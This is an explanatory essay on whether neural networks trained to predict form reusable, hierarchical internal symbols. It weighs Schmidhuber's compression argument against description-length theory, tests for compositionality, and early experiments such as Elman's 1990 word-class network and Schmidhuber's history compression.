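# Do neural networks trained to predict form reusable, hierarchical internal symbols?

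## What is being claimed, and what would count as a symbol?

A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers. Many of the best-known networks, including the language models behind chatbots, learn mostly by predicting what comes next in their data. Researchers have long argued over whether networks trained this way hold a mass of statistical associations or something like the symbols of logic or grammar, which stand for things and combine according to rules.

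Jürgen Schmidhuber's preprint *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) states the second view plainly. It is mainly about curiosity, which he treats as a drive to find data that an agent can learn to compress better. In Section 2.1, he argues that a system that compresses the history of its observations (he suggests a predictive neural network) will automatically create internal representations, or symbols, for things that often repeat. Because the sun comes up every day, it is more efficient to have an internal symbol such as *daylight*, "a short reusable piece of internal code", than to store the raw data each time. By the same reasoning, an agent would form a symbol for itself. He also writes that predictive networks "are often observed to create such internal (and hierarchical) codes" as they minimise their prediction error.

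Schmidhuber cites no study for that observation. He cites Huffman's 1952 coding method and his own 1996 paper with Heil on compressing text with a neural network, but for the earlier point that a compressor can save space by assigning short codes to events it can predict. A code in Huffman's sense is a string of bits in the compressed file, not a pattern of activity inside the predictor, so a short bit string for sunrise does not guarantee that any part of the network stands for daylight.

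### Inside a network

As Griffiths, Lake and colleagues explain in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), the basic idea has stayed the same since the first networks. Simple units, loosely modelled on neurons, send signals to one another along weighted links. Each unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its link, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function. The output is the unit's activation. The weights persist and store what the network has learned, while the activations change with every input. Researchers can record the activations of many units at one moment as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Here, a code is a pattern of activations that stands for some regularity in the input.

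A network trained by prediction takes in a stretch of data and assigns a probability to each thing that might come next, which for a language model means each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). If it gave the actual next item probability *p*, its surprise is −log₂ *p* bits. Surprise is 1 bit for an item given probability one half, 3 bits for one given one eighth, and about 0.0014 bits for a sunrise predicted at 99.9 per cent. The average surprise over the data is the prediction loss. Gradient descent then calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, and moves all the weights a small step in the better direction. Large language models train this way on trillions of tokens. No one specifies a code for daylight or for nouns in advance, so if the network has one, it acquired it in training.

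Researchers have two basic ways of looking for such a code. One is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from an activation vector. They collect activation vectors for many inputs, label each input (daylight or no daylight), and train the probe on these pairs. If it succeeds on inputs it wasn't trained on, the information is present in the activations, though the network may not use it.

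The other is an intervention, in which researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes as predicted. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A network takes in the sentence "the clever doctor helped the lawyer". Without changing the input, the researchers edit the network's internal vector so that "clever" applies to the lawyer instead of the doctor. The network then behaves as if the sentence had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

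### Three things called compression

The word "compression" covers at least three things in this literature, and an argument about one of them need not hold for the others.

Data compression means using a model's good predictions to encode data in fewer bits. For example, two commuters who both know the train timetable can text each other only about delays. Likewise, Schmidhuber's appendix explains that someone who has the predictor needs to store only the items it got wrong and when they occurred. If the predictor gives probabilities, likely items get few bits and unlikely ones get many, so a lower prediction loss is better data compression.

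In activation compression, the network's internal activity keeps less information about the input. A waiter compresses an order in this sense by remembering "two soups, one without cream" and forgetting how the customers phrased it.

Weight compression means that a network's parameters can be described in fewer bits. A child who knows that most English nouns add an *s* in the plural has less to remember than one who has memorised every plural, though both may give the same answers.

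A network can predict its training text well without compressing it. A very large network might predict the text almost perfectly because its weights amount to a copy of it. The loss would be tiny, but anyone who wanted to send the text this way would have to send the weights as well. In *On Learning to Think*, Schmidhuber (2015) counts both the bits that specify the network and the bits that encode its errors (a sum of the kind called description length), because a network scored on errors alone may "find" patterns in noise. He proposes a rough estimate of the network's bits, which multiplies the number of non-zero weights by a small constant for their precision. Keeping the sum low requires something beyond ordinary training on errors, such as an added penalty for complexity or the pruning of units and connections.

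In 2008, Schmidhuber formally measured compression by the length of the whole compressing program, which would include the network's weights. Yet his example of a better compressor is a network of the same size that predicts better, which improves only data compression. He concludes that the network will contain short reusable codes, which is a claim about its activity. The premise therefore concerns one kind of compression and the conclusion seems to concern another, so an argument is needed to connect them.

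### Two kinds of hierarchy

Schmidhuber does not say what he means by "hierarchical", and two readings are open.

On the first, general codes contain specific ones, as *animal* contains *dog*. The kind of compression Schmidhuber describes could produce this hierarchy. In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), he notes that where data fall into clusters, a compressor can encode each point as the centre of its cluster plus a few bits for the deviation. The 2008 paper applies the idea to faces by storing a prototype face and recording only how each new face differs from it. Repeating this within each cluster produces a tree of categories.

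The other reading is about parts and wholes. Words make up phrases and phrases make up sentences; dawn, daylight and dusk make up a day.

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn complained that their opponents confused membership in a category with the relation of part to whole. In their example, a network represents CUP with a set of small features, one of which is "has a handle". That feature places cups among the things that have handles, but it isn't a part of the CUP symbol in the way that the word "Mary" is a part of the sentence "John loves Mary". So if a network's activity for dogs overlaps with its activity for other animals, that is evidence of a hierarchy of categories, but not of symbols built from other symbols. A code spread over many units isn't evidence of such symbols either, because its physical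 parts may have no meaning of their own.

### Why a detector is not enough

A unit that becomes active whenever it is light outside is already close to a symbol in Schmidhuber's usage, since he explains the term as a pattern across "certain neural feature detectors". Two older works set stricter criteria, for reasons that still matter.

In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), Allen Newell and Herbert Simon defined symbols as physical patterns that can occur as components of larger structures, which they called expressions. Processes in the system create, modify, copy and destroy these expressions. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. The system can interpret an expression if it designates a process that the system can carry out. They also required that a symbol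 can designate any expression, that expressions persist until something changes them, and that the system can hold an essentially unlimited number of them. They set these requirements because they thought such a system had the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. The daylight unit arguably designates daylight, if the network's behaviour depends on daylight through that unit. But it is not a component of a larger expression, and no process builds new expressions from it.

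Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that anyone who knows English and can say "John loves the girl" can also say "the girl loves John". Someone who had learned English from an enormous phrase book could easily know only one of these, because each entry can be learned without the others. Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation was that thoughts, like sentences, have parts that recur in different positions, and that mental processes respond to how the parts are arranged. The arrangement must also cause the behaviour. They pointed out that changing the labels researchers write on a network's nodes does not change how the network runs. Researchers who label a feature in a language model today likewise need an intervention to show that the feature plays the role the label describes.

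Fodor and Pylyshyn considered whether adding detectors to a network would be enough, such as one for "John as the one who loves" and another for "Mary as the one who is loved", and found that this fails once a sentence has two clauses. If the detectors mark only who acts and who is acted on, "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" and "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" activate the same set. Finer detectors would distinguish these two sentences, but the number needed soon approaches the number of sentences in the language.

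McCoy and colleagues describe the modern version of the problem. If a network represented a sentence by adding together one vector each for *cats*, *chase* and *dogs*, then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation, because order doesn't affect a sum. The network needs a way to tie each filler (the item, such as *cats*) to a role (its position, such as subject).

Fodor and Pylyshyn took all this as a case against networks as models of the mind, though they allowed that a network could implement a symbolic machine. Behaviour of the kind they relied on no longer settles the question, so new evidence has to come partly from inside the networks. Griffiths and colleagues report that about 67 per cent of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, had syntactic structures found in no training sentence. They argue that networks now match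 much of the behaviour that people once offered as evidence for symbols, with some lapses, such as responses that change when a word is misspelled or capitalised differently.

### Four tests

These demands boil down to four tests. A code counts here as a symbol to the extent that it passes all of them.

1. It stays the same across surface forms. A daylight code should be the same for a bright beach and an overcast street, or for the English word and the German one.
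2. The network reuses it in new contexts. McCoy and colleagues fitted a role-and-filler description to a network's vectors using sentences in which *scientist* never appeared as the subject. The description went on to work for sentences in which it did.
3. It combines with other codes by role, so that the cats and the dogs in the chase do not get mixed up.
4. It affects the output. If researchers remove or change the code, the network's behaviour should change in the way the code's supposed meaning predicts.

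Schmidhuber himself names the second of these ("reusable"). The third does not appear in section 2.1, so a failure there would count against a strong reading of "symbol" but leave much of what he wrote unaffected.

A representation can pass one of these tests without passing the others. Researchers can extract a "function vector" from a language model's activity on a few examples, such as words paired with their opposites, and inject it when the model processes other text. The model then produces opposites without being told to, which is clear evidence of the causal effect that the fourth test requires. However, *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) cites earlier work in which such interventions changed behaviour but did not remain invariant when the input format changed, so the evidence for the fourth test did not support the first.

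In practice the answers also come in degrees. A formula in logic either contains the letter P or it doesn't, whereas activations are real numbers, so two codes can be nearly the same. McCoy and colleagues favour a middle position, that networks approximate symbol systems without matching them exactly. They took the activity of GPT-OSS, a language model from OpenAI, at the full stop that ends a sentence, and trained a second network to reconstruct the sentence from it. With activity from a middle layer, the accuracy was 0.71. When they replaced that activity with an approximation built from exact fillers and roles, accuracy rose to 0.96, even though the second network had trained only on the real activity. They think the best reading is that the clean structure is there in a blurred form. They allow that the blur may be only noise, but see reasons to suspect that it is useful.

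### Four claims in one

Schmidhuber's two sentences about symbols and codes contain four claims, and each could be false while the ones before it are true.

The weakest claim is that predictive networks contain codes for recurring things. The next is that these codes are hierarchical, in one or both senses. The third is that they work as symbols, and the four tests apply to this claim.

The last claim is that compression pressure causes these codes to form. Compression pressure is anything in the training objective, architecture or data that favors shorter codes. Finding symbol-like codes in a network that predicts well shows only that such codes and good prediction occur together. Testing the causal claim requires varying the pressure to see whether the codes change, while considering the data as a rival explanation. Griffiths and colleagues stress that today's most capable networks learn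 from the products of symbolic systems, such as natural language, mathematics and computer code. Schmidhuber's sunrise example used raw sensory input without words, whereas a language model is trained on text that contains the word "daylight" many times, so its code may come from the people who coined the word.

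## Why would good prediction favour short, reusable codes?

Schmidhuber argues that good prediction leads to data compression, which in turn leads to short internal codes. The first step is a theorem, but the second depends on what keeps the network simple, and the prediction loss alone may not do that.

### Prediction is data compression

An event with probability *p* has a surprise of −log₂ *p* bits, which is also the space an ideal encoding needs to record it. When *p* is 0.9, this is about 0.15 bits, but a file can only store whole bits. Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, avoids this problem by encoding a whole sequence as a single number.

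Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, illustrate arithmetic coding with the string AIXI. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first letters in proportion to their predicted probabilities. A has probability 0.45 and gets the interval from 0 to 0.45. The sender then divides that interval among the possible second letters in the same way. I has probability 0.6 after A and gets the interval from 0.09 to 0.36, whose width is 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27. After the last letter, the width equals the probability of the whole string, and the sender transmits a binary number that identifies the final interval. This takes about −log₂ of the width in bits, plus a bit or two for the entire message. A receiver with the same predictor can repeat the divisions and recover the letters.

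The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the length of the file is the total surprise, which equals the average prediction loss times the number of items. A network with a loss of 0.8 bits per letter compresses a million letters to 800,000 bits.

Delétang and colleagues compressed real files in this way. Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion weights, compressed the first billion bytes of English Wikipedia to 8.3 per cent of their original size, compared with 32.3 per cent for the standard program gzip. Later work builds on the equivalence. *Information Capacity* (2025), for example, rates language models by how well they compress text relative to the computation they need.

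The theorem concerns only the predictor's output probabilities. Two networks that assign the same probabilities produce the same file, even if their internal workings differ.

### What a reusable unit saves

A small example shows why a unit for something that recurs can pay. Take a text of 1,000 letters from an eight-letter alphabet, *a* to *h*. At 3 bits a letter it needs 3,000 bits. Suppose that the string *chafed* occurs *n* times, and add a ninth symbol, X, to stand for it. Each replacement puts one symbol in the place of six, so 1,000 − 5*n* symbols remain. With nine symbols to choose from, each now costs log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. The receiver also has to learn what X means, which takes six letters at 3 bits each. The total is

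(1,000 − 5*n*) × log₂ 9 + 18 bits.

With *n* = 100, this comes to about 1,603 bits, a little over half the original. With *n* = 1, it comes to 3,172 bits, which is more than without X. X starts to save bits at 12 occurrences, where the total is 2,998 bits, compared with 3,014 at 11.

At *n* = 1, the definition adds only 18 bits, while the larger alphabet adds about 170, because every other symbol then takes slightly more bits to encode. An encoding that gave each symbol a length of −log₂ of its actual frequency would add fewer bits for a rare X, and three occurrences would then be enough for X to save bits overall (leaving aside the bits needed to state the frequencies). Under either encoding, adding a symbol for a string that occurs only once doesn't save bits.

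Now suppose 40 of the 100 occurrences of *chafed* fall inside one particular 12-letter string. A tenth symbol, Y, can stand for this longer string. Its definition can spell out all 12 letters, or use X and spell out only the other six.

| Dictionary | Text (bits) | Definitions (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters only | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| X | 1,585 | 18 | 1,603 |
| X and Y, both spelled out | 864 | 54 | 918 |
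| X and Y, with Y defined through X | 864 | 40 | 904 |

The last row, a small part-whole hierarchy, is the shortest of the four descriptions, but the hierarchy itself saves only 14 bits. Defining the long string through X shortens a single dictionary entry, while having a symbol for the string saves bits at each of its 40 occurrences. The hierarchy saves more if many longer strings contain *chafed*, since each of their definitions gets shorter. Shorter definitions also make rarer units worthwhile. Once X exists, adding Y shortens the total description if Y occurs at least five times and its definition uses X. If the definition spells everything out, Y must occur at least six times.

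### Two-part description length

The last two columns before the total are an instance of a general formula. Let H be a model and D the data. The two-part description length is

|H| + |D:H|,

where |H| is the number of bits needed to state the model and |D:H| the number needed to encode the data with its help. The minimum description length principle recommends the model with the smallest sum. A more complicated model has to save more on the data than it costs to state. As Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, explain, a pattern that repeats can then go into the model once instead of into the encoded data many times.

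For a neural network, H is the architecture and the weights. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) points out that a weight is a real number, which could have infinitely many digits, so a description must fix a finite precision to have a definite length. |H| is what the previous section called weight compression, and |D:H| is the total prediction loss.

Kolmogorov complexity takes the idea to its limit by allowing any program as a description. The complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops. A very short program can print "ab" a million times, but a million coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list of results. Switching programming languages changes K(x) by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x. However, no general procedure computes K. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026),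 in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, conclude that K has little practical use and turn to explicit encodings, whose lengths give an upper bound on it.

Minimising the length of a description can produce sensible units from real text. *Identifying Hierarchical Structure in Sequences* (Nevill-Manning and Witten, 1997) presents Sequitur, a program with two rules. No pair of neighbouring symbols may occur twice in the description, so the program replaces a repeated pair with a new symbol. Each new symbol must occur more than once, or the program deletes it. Sequitur had no information about words, but when applied to the Bible it split *beginning* into *begin* and *ning*, and the French *commencement* into *commence* and *ment*. Some sequences, though, have two different descriptions that satisfy both rules, so brevity doesn't always determine a text's units.

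De Marcken (1996), in *Linguistic Structure as Composition and Perturbation*, minimised the two-part sum directly. His program started with single characters and added or deleted dictionary entries whenever it estimated that the total would fall. He ran it on the Brown corpus, a million words of American English, after removing all spaces and punctuation. The program recovered 90.5 per cent of the true words as units at some level of its trees, and 1.7 per cent conflicted with its divisions. It found nested units such as *national football league*, made of three words that were each made of smaller pieces. With spaces and punctuation left in, it needed 2.12 bits per character, including the dictionary, while gzip needed 2.95.

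The recall figure is less impressive than it looks because the trees contained about five times as many units as there were true words. Some units also reflected chance repetitions in the corpus. De Marcken notes that *scratching her nose* occurs five times, and that a program without access to meaning cannot distinguish this phrase from an idiom like *kicking the bucket*.

Both programs work with dictionaries, so they can save bits only by making units, and those units stand for strings. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) contrasts Kepler, who condensed two decades of planetary observations into three laws, with a stenographer who rewrites the same observations in shorthand. Both compress the data, but X is like the stenographer's shorthand. It stands for the letters *chafed* and would not help with a synonym, so it would fail the test of staying the same across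 surface forms.

### Measuring whether a code is built from parts

Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, apply description length to the network's activity instead of its data. They collect the activation vectors that a network produces for many inputs and call the whole collection Z. They then ask how the shortest program that outputs Z would work. If Z is compositional, they argue, the program has four ingredients:

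- a set of "sentences" W, one for each activation vector, made of discrete symbols. They need not resemble any human language;
- a language *p*_w, which says how probable each sentence is, so that common sentences take fewer bits;
- a semantics *f*, which turns each sentence into a vector;
- corrections for whatever *f* gets wrong.

The length of the program is the sum of the four:

K(Z) = K(*p*_w) + K(W | *p*_w) + K(*f*) + K(Z | W, *f*).

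The vertical bar means "given". The last term, for example, is the number of bits needed to produce Z exactly when W and *f* are already available. Representational compositionality is then the ratio

C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z | W),

where K(Z | W), the cost of producing the vectors once the sentences are known, is K(*f*) + K(Z | W, *f*). A high ratio means that the sentences carry most of the information and that a short rule turns them into activity.

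Suppose, for illustration, that the language and the sentences take 9,000 bits, the semantics 900 and the corrections 100. C(Z) is the total of 10,000 bits divided by the 1,000 bits for the semantics and corrections, or 10. The semantics can be this short if each word has its own vector and *f* joins the vectors together. A vocabulary of ten words then needs only ten vectors. If every three-word sentence instead had an arbitrary vector, as idioms have arbitrary meanings, *f* would be a table with 1,000 entries. If that table took 90,000 bits, C(Z) would fall to about 1.1.

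A definition based on compression alone would give a high score to a network that responded to every input with the same vector. Its activity would be extremely compressible, with a trivial semantics and no errors, but it would not be combining parts. The ratio stays near 1 for this network because the sentences have almost nothing to express, so the numerator is hardly larger than the denominator. The numerator therefore raises the ratio for codes that can express many different things. This matches a hypothesis from research on language evolution that languages become compositional when they must express many things and also stay simple.

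Elmoznino and colleagues checked the definition on vectors they had generated themselves, so they knew every term. With the size of the vectors fixed, C(Z) rose as the sentences got longer. It rose and then fell as the vocabulary grew, since with a huge vocabulary each word can express what would otherwise take a whole sentence. It fell when the table had entries for groups of words instead of single words.

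Nobody can compute C(Z) for a real network. Besides the general problem with K, doing so would require searching an exponentially large space of languages, sentences and semantics for the best combination. Researchers can train other networks to find a good combination, but this gives only upper bounds on the lengths involved, and a ratio of two upper bounds may be too high or too low. Estimation is easier if researchers supply the sentences themselves, for example by using the English text the network was reading. They then measure how well the network's activity fits that language, which may not be the language that fits it best.

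A high C(Z) would be good evidence that codes combine. It would not show that they affect the output, because C(Z) is defined only by the network's activity, not by how the network uses that activity. The definition also does not involve prediction, so a network could predict well with a high or low C(Z) unless something about learning to predict favours a high one.

### Prediction without units

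A predictor can shorten the encoding of *chafed* just as much without having anything that corresponds to X. In the nine-symbol encoding, each X takes 3.17 bits. A predictor that works letter by letter and assigns the same probabilities also uses 3.17 bits in total for *chafed*. The letter *c* can occur by itself or as the start of *chafed*, so it has probability 2/9 and takes 2.17 bits. An *h* after it takes 0.85 bits, the *a* takes 0.13, and the last three letters, which are almost certain by then, take about 0.02 together.

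This holds well beyond the example. In *Greedy Macro Text Compression*, Witten and Bell (1987) considered compressors that, at each step, replace as many letters as they can with one dictionary entry. Most dictionary methods in the literature work this way. They showed how to convert any such compressor into one that predicts symbol by symbol and compresses exactly as well. They advised researchers who wanted better compression to work on prediction rather than dictionaries. Ten years later, Nevill-Manning and Witten called the predictive models "extremely opaque" because they revealed no hierarchy in the text.

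The letter-by-letter predictor must still keep track of the string it is reading. It has to expect *f* after *cha*, but may not after *ha* in another setting, so its internal state must reflect that *chafed* is under way. If the string also affects what comes much later, that state has to last. This is enough to support the weakest of Schmidhuber's claims, that predictive networks contain codes for recurring things, but it doesn't show that a network uses the same code wherever the string occurs.

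Limits on computation give a better reason to expect shared units. Finzi and colleagues use the example of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. Some patterns travel across the grid and collide in regular ways. A predictor with unlimited time could compute every cell without the concept of a moving object. With limited time, computing every cell is too slow, so the predictor does better if it learns shared units, in this case the types of object and how they behave.

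An experiment by Delétang and colleagues fits the idea that units help when capacity is scarce. They trained networks of different sizes on Wikipedia text, split into either single characters or ready-made chunks from a dictionary. Switching from characters to a dictionary of 20,000 chunks helped the smallest network, with 200,000 weights, compress its test text to 19.3 per cent of its original size instead of 22.9. The same switch worsened compression for the largest network, with 38 million weights, from 6.4 to 9.0 per cent. This is weak evidence, because dictionaries of 1,000 or 2,000 chunks hurt even the smallest network, and the largest may have done well on characters because it formed better units of its own.

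### A model that costs nothing

Ordinary training lowers |D:H| but does not penalise |H|. Chinchilla's 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, so including them raises its compressed size for the one-gigabyte Wikipedia file from 8.3 per cent of the original to about 14,008 per cent. A network with 3.2 million weights goes only from 17.0 to 17.7 per cent, so it compresses the file far better than Chinchilla when weights are counted.

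This matters most for hierarchy. In the table above, the text is 864 bits long with either dictionary that contains Y. The two dictionaries differ only in their definitions, which count towards |H|, so prediction loss alone would not favour the nested one.

The best reply is that counting weights exaggerates what a trained network costs to describe, and that learning carries a hidden charge for complexity. Suppose that sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first item using the network's prediction, and both then train their copies on that item. They do the same with the second item, and so on. The copies stay identical throughout, so the receiver ends up with the trained network although no one has sent a single weight. This is called prequential coding, and its cost is the sum of the surprises along the way:

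−log₂ *p*₀(*d*₁) − log₂ *p*₁(*d*₂) − log₂ *p*₂(*d*₃) − …,

where *p*ₜ is the network's prediction after training on *t* items. Subtract the bits that the fully trained network would need for the same data, and the remainder, called the regret, is roughly the cost of the model. On a plot of loss against training time, it is the area between the curve and its final level. By this measure, as *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) puts it, a simple model is one that a network learns quickly.

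Shared codes reduce the total loss a learner accumulates during training. Suppose a text has ten words for daylight, and the same letter, one of eight possible letters, always follows all of them. A learner that keeps a separate record for each word starts with no idea of the letter each time, so it loses 3 bits on each word, or 30 in total. A learner that already treats the ten words as one thing loses only 3 bits. Both then predict perfectly, so the 27-bit difference appears early in the loss curve but not in the final loss.

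In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) proved that, for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper bound on a description length of the trained weights. In experiments with image classifiers on two standard datasets, the regret also tracked the gap between performance on training data and on new data, with correlations of 0.9 or more. The experiments did not look for codes inside the networks. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), which uses a similar measure, states that the measure captures predictive compression and not information at the level of representations.

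The reply has another gap, because regret measures how much a network's complexity adds to the total loss over training, and gradient descent is not designed to minimise that total. It reduces the loss at each step. Training will favour simple solutions only if something makes them easier to reach. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) describes one candidate. If a large share of possible weight settings produce nearly the same predictions, those predictions have a short description relative to that architecture. An architecture therefore favours some solutions before training begins, though these need not be the ones that people would describe with a few symbols.

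Even a full penalty on |H| would have less influence as the data grew, because, as Buchanan and colleagues point out, the length of a fixed dictionary becomes negligible relative to the amount of data. In the example, nesting saves 14 bits whether the text has a thousand letters or a billion. But more data also justify more units, and nesting saves more when more units share parts. Finzi and colleagues likewise argue that the amount of structure worth storing in the model typically grows with the dataset.

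The argument for reusable codes is strongest when data are scarce relative to what there is to learn, and weakest for a large network that has seen every combination many times. Queloz and Beckmann expect networks trained only for accuracy to drift towards complicated solutions that no one can read. They think people reach compact principles partly because they have to explain themselves and teach others, which a network trained on prediction does not have to do. Researchers can also add a penalty for complexity by training networks to minimise description length directly.

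### Would the best code look like noise?

If shorter descriptions are better, the shortest should be best, but it may contain nothing recognisable. If the run 0110 turned up in a compressed file more often than expected by chance, a new unit for 0110 could make the file shorter. A file that nobody can shorten therefore has no such patterns left. Buchanan and colleagues conclude that optimal encodings that approach Kolmogorov complexity would be "nearly random or structureless".

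Hierarchies of categories have a related problem. If one unit is active for animals and another for dogs, the *animal* unit adds no information when the *dog* unit is active, because every dog is an animal. Schmidhuber mentions an alternative, the factorial code, whose components are statistically independent, so that none of them helps to predict another. Separate *animal* and *dog* units don't meet this condition. A code without the redundancy would mark *animal* and then add only what distinguishes dogs from other animals.

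Buchanan and colleagues reply that the purpose of learning a distribution is to use it repeatedly and easily in future predictions, which requires an organised representation. They add a separate objective to obtain one. This is sensible engineering, but by adding it they concede that the organisation comes from the demand for ease of use and not from compression.

A better reply separates the two parts of the description, the program and the data encoded with it. Finzi and colleagues consider all programs that can assign probabilities to the data within a given time limit, and choose the one that minimises its own length plus the expected length of the encoded data. They call the length of this program the epiplexity of the data and treat it as the amount of structure. They count the expected length of the encoded data as randomness. A long series of coin tosses has almost no epiplexity,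 because the best program is a tiny one that assigns equal probability to every outcome. Text and pictures have more. An ideal description therefore puts the regularities in the program and most of the noise in the encoded data.

The shortest program has no redundant bits, so its text would look random too, but it can still call the same subroutine a hundred times when it runs. Likewise, a well-compressed version of the example text looks like noise to anyone without the dictionary, but a receiver who has it decodes X a hundred times. A network's activity is more like the running program than its text. The activity consists of thousands of numbers, many of which may be redundant, and the prediction loss does nothing to make it as short as possible. The objection therefore applies only to the argument that symbols should form because the codes are *maximally* short.

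### Short codes without sharp edges

A short code may also be a quantity instead of a symbol. The light on a cloudless day changes smoothly from dawn to noon, and one number for the height of the sun predicts it better than the label *daylight*. Elmoznino and colleagues acknowledge that continuous activity like this scores low on their measure, because discrete sentences only approximate it and correcting the errors takes many bits. They add that a continuous code with few dimensions might compress it well, and that an equivalent definition for continuous parts may be possible.

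Compression favours discrete categories when the data form clusters. Suppose a light sensor has 1,024 levels, so a reading takes 10 bits. If half the readings are spread evenly over a band of 16 levels for day and the other half over a separate band of 16 for night, each reading needs only 1 bit to label the band and 4 for the position within it. If the readings are spread evenly over all 1,024 levels, a 1-bit label can identify which half of the range a reading is in, but the position within that half takes another 9 bits, so the total is still 10.

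The four tests do not require a code to be all-or-nothing. A graded code could represent brightness the same way on a beach and in a street, work in new contexts, and change the network's predictions when researchers turn it up or down. It could also fill a role, such as the brightness of the window rather than the lamp, without any sharp line between day and night. Every stored number has finite precision, so even a continuous code is really a long list of discrete values, but this doesn't help much, since the marks on a ruler are also discrete and don't combine like words.

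## What did earlier predictive networks show in text, vision and speech?

Schmidhuber wrote in 2008 that predictive networks often form hierarchical codes. He could have cited a 1990 network with a vocabulary of 29 words, his own 1991 system, or a 1999 model of the visual cortex. Larger networks trained on product reviews and recorded speech came later.

### Word classes from word order

Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, asked whether a network could learn grammatical categories from word order alone. He wrote a program that generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as *woman smash plate*, by filling templates (a human, a verb of destruction, something fragile) from a small vocabulary. He then joined the sentences into one stream with no full stops. Each word entered the network as a list of 31 digits, with a 1 in a position unique to that word and 0s everywhere else,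 so the input made *cat* no more like *dog* than like *smash*.

The network's task was to predict the next word, and it had 150 hidden units between its input and output. At each step, these units received the current word and a copy of their own activations from the previous step, which served as a memory. After six passes through the stream, the outputs were close to the true probabilities of the possible next words. The average cosine between the two, which is 1 when the proportions match exactly, was 0.916.

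Elman then froze the weights, ran the stream through once more and saved the hidden vector at every word. He averaged each word's vectors over all its contexts and clustered the 29 averages. The resulting tree was a hierarchy of categories, like *animal* and *dog*. It separated verbs from nouns and divided the verbs by whether they take an object. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, the animates into humans and animals, and the animals into large and small.

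Hierarchical clustering joins the closest items into groups, then joins the closest groups, until only one group is left. It returns a tree for any set of vectors, including random ones, so a tree is not evidence in itself. The match between the tree's branches and the categories in Elman's sentence generator supports Elman's claim, because the clustering did not use those categories.

Tony Plate pointed out a subtler problem with the averaging, which Elman reports in a footnote. A hidden vector reflects the preceding words as well as the current one. *Cookie* and *bread* both follow *eat*, so their averages could be similar even in a network that had learned nothing. Elman therefore clustered the individual vectors too, and reports the same tree, with no occurrence of any word on another word's branch. That is good evidence that each word had its own code, but weaker evidence that the network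 learned the classes, because words with the same neighbours might also end up close together in an untrained network. Elman reports no comparison with an untrained network run on the same sentences, which would have shown how much of the tree came from learning.

The same doubt applies to his best-known test. He replaced *man* everywhere with a new word, *zog*, and ran the trained network without further learning. *Zog* took *man*'s place in the tree, much as a person might guess an unfamiliar word's meaning from context. But *zog* followed exactly the same words as *man* had, so averaging would push it towards that place anyway.

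The individual vectors may also reflect roles. With some exceptions, the vectors for *boy* at the start of a sentence clustered apart from those for *boy* at the end, and the same was true of *girl*. The code for a noun therefore seems to have varied consistently with its position. Elman did not edit the vectors to see whether the predictions changed, so the fourth test, an effect on the output, remained unresolved.

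Related experiments used sequences with longer dependencies. In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988) trained the same kind of network on strings from a small artificial grammar and found that its hidden states encoded as much of the path through the grammar as mattered for prediction. In a follow-up, Elman used sentences such as *boys who Mary chases feed cats*, where the form of *feed* depends on a noun four words back.

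### Passing on only the surprises

In another experiment in his 1990 paper, Elman studied parts and wholes by training a smaller network on 200 sentences, presented as a stream of letters without spaces. The prediction error was high at the start of each word and fell as the word went on, so the peaks roughly marked the word boundaries.

A year later, Schmidhuber's *Learning Unambiguous Reduced Sequence Descriptions* described a system that builds a hierarchy out of such peaks. He called the principle history compression.

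1. A network at the bottom reads every item and learns to predict the next one.
2. When its predictions stop improving, its weights are fixed and a second network is added above it.
3. Whenever the lower network fails to predict an item, the upper one receives that item and the time at which it occurred. Otherwise the upper network does nothing.
4. The upper network learns to predict its own next input. When it stops improving, a third network is added, and so on.

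On Elman's letters, the second network would receive mainly the beginnings of words. Leaving out the predictable letters loses no information, as in any data compression by prediction. It also makes learning easier for the second network, because two related events separated by many predictable steps in the original sequence may be neighbours in the shortened one, and a recurrent network learns a link between neighbours much more easily.

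Schmidhuber also tried to compress the hierarchy into a single network. An "automatizer" receives every input and passes the ones it fails to predict to a "chunker". The automatizer is also trained to predict the chunker's internal state. If it succeeds, it acquires the chunker's codes, makes fewer errors and passes on fewer and fewer inputs. On a task where the relevant events were 20 steps apart, conventional recurrent networks had not improved after more than a million training sequences, while most runs of the two-network system needed fewer than 5,000. Some of the automatizer's hidden units had learned to retain information across the 20 steps.

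These results are good evidence that codes for longer stretches of a sequence are useful. They provide little evidence about whether such codes arise on their own, because Schmidhuber supplied the levels and the rule for what passes between them. Even in the two-network version, the automatizer was explicitly trained to copy the chunker's codes.

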